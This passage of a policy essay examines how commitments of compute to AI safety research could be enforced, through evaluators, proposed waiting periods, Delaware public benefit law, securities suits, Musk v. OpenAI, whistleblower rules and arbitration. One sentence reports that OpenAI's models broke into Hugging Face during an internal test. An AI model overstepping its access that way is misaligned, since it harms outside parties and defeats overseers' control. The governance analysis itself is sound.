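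The independence of outside evaluators is a further concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties would make a favourable finding less convincing than an unfavourable one, though they do not show that anyone has softened a finding.

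Anthropic's own June proposal would address part of this problem. It would require developers to use at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and it would set up a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A contract worth $200 million a year would conflict with the rule on financial ties unless the law exempted fees for the evaluation itself. A regulator could make that exemption unnecessary by charging all developers a levy and paying the evaluators from it.

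### Telling safety research from capability research

Even an independent evaluator with full access has to decide which jobs count as safety research. Suppose a developer ran 50,000 jobs under its safety teams' account code in one quarter. An evaluator samples 200 at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used, and finds that 15 percent of them were ordinary product work. Product work then probably used between 10 and 20 percent of the teams' compute. Examining 800 jobs would halve that margin of error.

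A larger sample would not resolve disagreement about which jobs count as safety. Perhaps another 40 of the 200 jobs trained a model to find security flaws in software. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and such work helps protect its models from theft. But a model that is better at finding flaws is also a better programmer and a more capable hacker. If one evaluator counts those jobs as safety and another doesn't, their results will differ by 20 percentage points, far more than the sampling error.

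Researchers' intentions help only a little in deciding whether a job was safety research, since a team can sincerely want to make a model safer and also produce a method that speeds up development of the next one. Checking how the results were used helps in some cases, because a job whose main product went straight into a training run for a stronger model was probably not pure safety research. But honesty training should also go into the next model, or the public gets no benefit from it. An evaluator could ask teams to record each large job's purpose before it starts, then check how they used the results. That would expose false descriptions but would not settle how to classify work that serves both purposes.

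The distinction will matter more if developers have to observe waiting periods. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work are exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, and that the announcement does not mention anyone checking that the wait is observed or publishing a log of the jobs.

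Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A capability team that passed off its work as exempt safety research could then use the strongest model up to three months early. That is a much stronger reason to relabel work than improving a percentage in an annual report. A regulator could limit the exemption to a short list of uses, such as testing and monitoring the new model, and require an evaluator's approval for anything else, though this would also delay some valuable safety research.

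### The proposal to block training

Amodei's waiting period is one of five principles for legislation in an essay he published on 30 November 2026. The others are mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development. Before training a frontier model or using it internally, a developer would have to assess its alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. According to Mathur, regulators could then block a model's commercial release, or its internal training or deployment, if they judged the risks unacceptable.

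The power over training and internal use would go well beyond Europe's power to restrict models on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that could act only at release would have been too late. A regulator could also use the power to protect safety compute without specifying what share of compute must go to safety, much as OpenAI's safety committee could by holding back a release.

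Amodei proposes to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator with this power would judge the results of safety work instead of the resources used for it. A developer could meet the standard using 3 percent of its compute, or fail after using 20 percent. This avoids most of the dispute over what counts as safety research, but it depends on tests that can measure safety reliably. Research that isn't needed for approval would still have little protection from diversion.

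Anthropic's position on blocking models has changed during the year. In June its proposal included authority to block risky models, and it said federal law should replace state law only if the federal law was at least as strict. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. Tech Trenches reports that under the draft only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have replaced some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation.

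Few regulators could prove an imminent risk on that scale before a training run had begun, so the draft probably would not have protected safety budgets. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. The essay names no bill text or sponsor for its waiting period.

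### Incumbents and arbitrary power

Many critics of Amodei's plan think it would protect large developers from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shape the rules and keep new competitors out. The cost of evaluators illustrates his concern. Accenture's reported fee averages $200 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at the rate of early 2026. The same fee would equal 40 percent of the compute spending of a challenger that spends $500 million a year on it, though a smaller company could presumably buy a smaller evaluation.

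Applying the law only to developers at or near the frontier would spare most new companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering large developers instead of particular models, partly because a threshold based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date. Their approach suits safety budgets well because budgets belong to companies, not models. It does not fully answer Le Pogam, because a challenger would have to meet all the duties at once, just as it began to compete with the leaders. Phasing in the duties by revenue would make this more gradual, but regulators would then supervise a small company with a dangerous model less closely.

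Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. Critics already had an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter placing its models Fable 5 and Mythos under export restrictions. The government acted on evidence of a possible way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could no longer offer the models to foreign nationals, in theory including its own employees, so it withdrew them from everyone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the government for acting behind closed doors on reports the public had not seen.

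Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* compares the episode to a country that has no drug regulator and suddenly bans a drug after some patients fall ill. On this view, the lack of a legal procedure left officials free to move within weeks from almost no control to very strict control. Federal testing before release was also voluntary, and in September its standards were still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

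Amodei proposes a defined administrative process in which an agency would set the capability thresholds, official or licensed testers would measure models against them, and a statute would grant the power to block. A developer would know the standard before committing its chips, and a court could compare the agency's decision with the law. Officials would still have a lot of discretion, because they would have to judge whether safety has kept up with capability. Written reasons, a right of appeal and short deadlines would limit that discretion. A developer that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its lead, but an agency that has only a few days may approve a run it does not understand.

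In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. That would help people injured by a model, but a safety team that lost its chips, or a member of the public who relied on a compute pledge, would still need a legal right to complain.

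## Where no court will hear the complaint

A claimant needs four things to challenge a cut in safety compute: a right to complain, a binding duty that the cut breaks, a court with jurisdiction (the power to decide that particular dispute), and enough time for the court to act before its order becomes useless.

Suppose a developer's board has reserved 10,000 chips for safety research. On a Monday morning, the chief executive moves 5,000 of them to a large training run without asking the board. By the time the run starts on Friday morning, the safety teams have lost 480,000 chip-hours.

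If the company had promised the chips only in a public statement, it probably had no legal duty to leave them where they were. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 IPO prospectus, though the motto did not bind the company.

Even when a developer has a legal duty, the law may let only someone other than the person complaining enforce it. If the developer had promised the 10,000 chips in a contract with a university laboratory, the laboratory could sue, but the company's own researchers, whose experiments stopped on Monday, generally could not.

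A dispute over jurisdiction can last longer than the training run at issue. Bylaws may require stockholders to sue in one state's courts, and employment contracts may require staff to use private arbitration. The investors who sued in 2024 over chips meant for Tesla were still arguing in September 2026 about which state's courts should hear the case.

Time is the hardest problem in this example. An American court can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two, but someone has to find out about the cut and ask for one. The claimant must show a plausible case and a harm that money can't repair, such as lost research time, and the judge weighs that harm against the cost to the company. If the training run needs 60,000 chips that would sit idle in the meantime, each day of delay wastes 1.44 million chip-hours, or about $2.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Courts usually make the claimant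 put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. For a two-week delay that could be about $40 million, which few researchers or campaign groups could provide.

### One cut under six kinds of promise

The same cut leads to different claims depending on how the company promised the chips.

| Basis of the promise | Who could sue | Where | For what | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody for the chips; perhaps someone who lost money by relying on the pledge | A state court, or arbitration for staff | Compensation | No binding duty |
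| Company policy | Usually nobody outside the company | Usually nowhere, though the board can order the chips returned | Nothing, unless a law makes the policy binding | No binding duty to outsiders |
| Public benefit charter | Stockholders with enough shares | Usually the Delaware Court of Chancery | An order to the directors | Standing, then deference to the directors |
| Charitable restriction | The state attorney general, the charity's directors, sometimes a donor | A state court | Return of the resources, or removal of those responsible | The official has to find out and choose to act |
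| Contract | The other party, or an outsider with rights under the contract | The court or arbitrator that the contract names | Money, sometimes an order to perform | The other party may prefer not to sue |
| Statute | Usually a public official | The court that the statute names | A penalty, sometimes an order | Few statutes cover compute, and penalties come late |

Because a charity's beneficiaries are often the public at large, American states give standing to enforce its purpose mainly to the attorney general. If anyone who cared about a charity could sue it, lawsuits might use up the money meant for its work. But an attorney general's office has limited staff and may have political reasons to leave a large employer alone.

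A charitable restriction would not normally cover the 5,000 chips, because they belong to a business. OpenAI is a partial exception. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it when it restructured in October 2025. One is an annual public report on the corporation's progress toward its mission, with the first due about a year later. The group wants the report to give specific numbers for the resources that the safety committee receives, so that outsiders can track them from year to year. The attorneys general could press OpenAI for a missing report, but OpenAI could publish a report on time and leave out how much compute the safety teams had.

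OpenAI, like Anthropic, has written a compliance framework that is weaker than its voluntary policy. It published the document, called the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain reports that it leaves out a commitment in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities.

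### Who may enforce a public benefit

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, however, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Anthropic's charter names the long-term benefit of humanity, but a person can't sue merely as one of the people meant to benefit.

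Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only if they own enough of the company on the day they sue. Individually or together, they must own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2 percent or shares worth $2 million.

Anthropic sought a valuation of about $1.3 trillion for its listing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (2026). Two percent of that is $26 billion, which is 13,000 times the alternative of $2 million, or about 0.00015 percent of the company. Two percent is also roughly 262 million shares, based on the 13.09 billion that International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* gave for the planned offering, which Anthropic later enlarged. The $2 million would buy about 20,583 shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17,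 reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

Listing therefore allowed far more of Anthropic's stockholders to sue. A pension fund could easily hold $2 million of its shares, and so could a few employees together, since the offering made thousands of them millionaires. OpenAI has not listed, and at its $852 billion valuation during its trial against Musk, claimants would need about $17 billion of its shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns far more than that, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the board it would be suing.

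Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't use this rule. It holds a single share with no economic rights, which is neither 2 percent of the company nor worth $2 million. It can replace the directors it elects, but it would need a large stockholder's help to enforce the balancing duty in court.

Delaware has made the rule stricter since 2019. The Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, like the one over Tesla's chips. The current text applies the threshold to "any individual, derivative or any other type of action", so a small stockholder can't avoid it by suing in their own name instead of on the company's behalf. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) already describes the broader rule. The state amended its corporation law again, effective 1 August 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General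 Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to three other sections.

Anyone bringing a derivative suit must also generally have owned shares when the cut took place, so an activist who learns of it later can't buy shares and then sue. The plaintiff must first ask the board to act, or explain why asking would be pointless, and drafting that letter may take days.

### How far judges defer to directors

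A stockholder who meets these conditions still faces a standard that is very forgiving to directors. Delaware law treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if it was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the board had met on Sunday, read one paper about the late training run and another from the head of safety, and voted to release the 5,000 chips. Some sensible people would have voted the same way, so a claim would almost certainly fail. The judge would not decide whether the safety experiments were worth more than the training run.

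In the example, the chief executive bypassed the board, so the directors made no decision that a judge could defer to. A stockholder could argue that he breached his duties by ignoring the board's reservation. That would be an ordinary claim against an officer, and the $2 million threshold might not apply. Suing the directors for failing to supervise him would be harder, because Delaware courts require proof of bad faith. If the board approved the move on Thursday, the company would have little reason to sue him.

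Directors also seldom have to pay damages for getting the balance wrong. A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A company can therefore use its charter to protect directors from damages. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, even if a faster training run would make that stock more valuable.

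The public benefit form is more useful to directors who want to protect safety than to stockholders who want to make them do it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. Musk offered so much money that the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors can refuse to take chips from safety research even when customers would pay more for them, but a stockholder could rarely force them to refuse. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

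Directors must give stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. It must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and factual information based on those standards. The law lets the board choose the standards, and one could be the safety teams' share of compute, which stockholders could then compare from one statement to the next. The company doesn't have to make the statement public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

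### What securities suits protect

Investors have a separate right to sue when false statements cost them money, as Twitter investors did over Musk's purchase of the company. On 13 May 2022 Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7 percent that day. A San Francisco jury found in March 2026 that he had misled investors, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). The jury rejected the claim of a wider scheme to defraud them, and the judge later set aside its finding on a second post. The investors' lawyer estimates that Musk could owe $2.6 billion, though no court has ordered him to pay it. Musk appealed, arguing among other things that the investors had not shown that his statements caused their losses.

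A similar suit could follow the cut in safety compute if the developer's shares trade publicly. Suppose that on Wednesday, two days after the cut, the company tells investors that its safety teams have 10,000 chips. Someone buys $100,000 of shares on Thursday. In June a model causes serious damage, the public learns of the missing research and the shares fall 15 percent. The buyer could claim whatever part of the $15,000 loss was caused by the truth coming out, if the company knew that its statement was false or was reckless about it.

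A securities fraud suit can compensate investors, but it doesn't return any compute to the safety teams. The main federal rule against securities fraud also lets investors sue only if they bought or sold shares, not if they simply held them. If the share price rose on news of the diversion because investors expected a faster training run to increase profits, someone who bought shares beforehand would have no loss to claim. The threat of a suit therefore gives a company a reason to describe its safety compute accurately, or to say nothing specific about it, but little reason to maintain it.

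### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk also tried to enforce OpenAI's original charitable purpose. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million through an intermediary. In 2024 he sued, claiming that the company and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unfairly enriched themselves. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

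The trial ended in May 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its trust. Nine jurors advised the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), the verdict form first asked whether Musk had sued too late. If the jurors answered yes, they were to skip the questions about the trust. On 18 May, after less than two hours, they unanimously answered yes, and the judge adopted their verdict.

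Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. Any harm before August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, was too old to sue over, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he did not grasp the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier.

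The case therefore did not decide how far a charitable purpose binds an AI developer. It neither approved OpenAI's restructuring nor found that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Musk promised to appeal, but part of the case was still open, including claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition. Parties usually cannot appeal until the whole case ends. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once. Several months later she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. The International Business Times headline about an appeal refers to a different suit, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

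The time limit matters for safety compute because a shortfall can build up slowly. In Musk's case, there was no single day on which OpenAI had clearly changed its purpose, so the two sides could argue over when he should have noticed. A researcher who watched a compute allocation shrink over eight quarters would have the same difficulty. With the 20 percent pledge, OpenAI might also argue that a claimant who sued before July 2027 was too early, because the four years were not over, and that one who waited was too late, because the warning signs had appeared in 2023. A dated record of every cut would at least establish when the time limit began to run.

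Musk's position also shows who can afford a case like this. He owns a competitor of OpenAI, whose lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A rival has the money to sue and a strong reason to look for breaches. But it can also settle on terms that suit itself, whereas an attorney general enforcing the same purpose would at least be acting for the public. In July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator to try to resolve the whole dispute.

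### Agreements that no court enforces

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Its promises of internal controls and outside auditors are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Nobody could sue under it over the 5,000 chips. Even if the accord were binding, the company would not have broken it, because it does not require any specific amount of compute for safety.

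An internal control that no court will enforce could still have some indirect legal effect. If a company tells customers or investors that an outside auditor has confirmed its controls, that is a factual claim, and regulators or investors can act if it is false. The auditor might also notice that the chief executive bypassed the board and report it to the directors. But unless its contract with the company says otherwise, the auditor could sue only for its fees.

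Promises between competitors are even weaker. In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, but two public statements do not normally make a contract, since neither company gave the other anything in exchange. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the company's restraint on the pace of development depend on the rest of the industry. If one company broke such an understanding, the others could respond only by speeding up, which would hurt the public as well as the company at fault.

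A signed contract between AI developers to slow their training might not be enforceable, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a court will not enforce an illegal agreement. Customers could also sue the companies for damages. An agreement to share safety findings or use the same evaluators would carry much less legal risk. Congress could also exempt agreements on the pace of training from antitrust law, preferably with an official who checks that they concern safety and not prices.

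OpenAI's charter has long included a promise of this kind, to give way to and help a developer closer to safely building human-level AI. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require the corporation to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, so the two officials have some basis for asking about the promise. The developer OpenAI was supposed to help would probably have no right to demand anything.

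Governments can make unenforceable agreements too. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only with their consent, and neither country has given a general consent that is still in force. The dialogue could help one government learn of an accident in the other country, but it doesn't cover how companies divide their chips, so neither government would learn from it that a developer had halved its safety compute.

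### Substitutes for a court

Four other arrangements could help when an ordinary lawsuit is unavailable or too slow. They vary widely in what they can force a company to do.

| Substitute | What it can compel | What it can only expose |
|---|---|---|
| Published overrides | Nothing, unless the cut has to wait for publication | Who ordered the cut and which rule it broke |
| Protected whistleblowers | Compensation or a job back if the company retaliates | The cut itself |
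| Arbitration | Whatever the contract promised | Usually little, because hearings are private |
| Outsiders' contractual rights | Notice, access to records, or replacement compute | Whatever the contract lets the outsider publish |

#### Published overrides

A published record of overrides would reach customers and investors, unlike the staff report in the proposed framework for government contracts, but it would not return chips that had already been diverted. The prospect of publication might make the chief executive ask the board before diverting them. It will deter him much less if he expects customers and investors to approve of the faster training run.

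#### Protected whistleblowers

The company decides what to publish, so someone inside may have to report a cut that management prefers to hide. California's SB 53 bars companies from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for going to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

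These conditions leave out many diversions. If the company had promised the 5,000 chips only in a public pledge, and losing them created no specific danger, a researcher who reported the cut might have no protection under the act. The act does not protect a disclosure to a newspaper either, although newspapers supplied most of what the public knows about OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. At a listed company, federal law also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud, but that would help the researcher only if the company had misled investors about the chips.

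A whistleblower can still get a quick response. A researcher could call the attorney general's office, and a question from that office the next day might persuade the company to wait. If the company fired the researcher instead, a court might order compensation years later. Researchers who hold valuable shares or need a work visa may not want to take that risk, even if the law protects them.

#### Arbitration

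In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to have a private person decide their disputes. A court will normally enforce the decision without reopening the merits. Arbitration can also be fast. Under its commercial rules, the American Arbitration Association appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day of a request. A party that learned of the cut on Monday could have an arbitrator by Tuesday and perhaps an order by Friday. If the company ignored the order, the other party would still need a judge to enforce it.

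Arbitration helps only people whose contracts provide for it. A company that sends its employees' complaints to private arbitration may also keep evidence about a cut to safety compute out of public court files. An agreement about safety compute should therefore let the parties publish the arbitrator's decision, with trade secrets removed.

#### Contractual rights for outsiders

A developer could by contract give an outside body the standing to sue that the law does not. Anthropic's trust agreement does this narrowly. As the trust's lawyers described it in 2023, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Those are mostly people with a financial interest in the company. OpenAI's safety committee also has contractual approval rights, but the foundation, with its overlapping board, would have to decide whether to sue over them.

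Ben & Jerry's shows that even an independent body with contractual rights can act too late. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, the agreement gave an independent board responsibility for its social mission. In 2022 that board sued to block the sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company, but Unilever had already completed it. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the two sides later settled. A Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter presents the case as a warning for AI companies. According to Fortune, only three companies have ever given such a body power to override investors, so there is little experience to draw on.

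A contract for safety compute between the developer and an independent research institute could avoid that delay. Suppose it requires the developer to give five business days' notice before any cut below 10,000 chips and to let the institute see the scheduler's log. If the developer made such a cut on Monday without notice, the institute would see it in the log that day and have a clear breach to take to an emergency arbitrator.

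The contract would also have to say what the institute would receive if the developer broke it. The institute loses nothing when the developer's safety teams lose chips, so a court might award it almost no damages. The developer could instead pay money in advance into a separate account, which the institute could use to rent replacement chips for the safety teams if the reservation fell short. At $2 per chip-hour, 5,000 chips cost $1.68 million a week, so $20 million would last almost 12 weeks. The training run could still start on Friday, but the experiments would continue as long as a cloud company had chips available and the developer let its researchers use them.

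A developer might accept such a contract to recruit researchers who no longer trust pledges, or to persuade a government that a stricter law is unnecessary. Its managers would reasonably worry that the institute might leak secrets or use its rights to bargain for something else. The contract could limit the institute to checking the number of chips and paying for replacements, and give it no say over the training run. Like an outside evaluator, the institute should not depend on the developer for most of its income.
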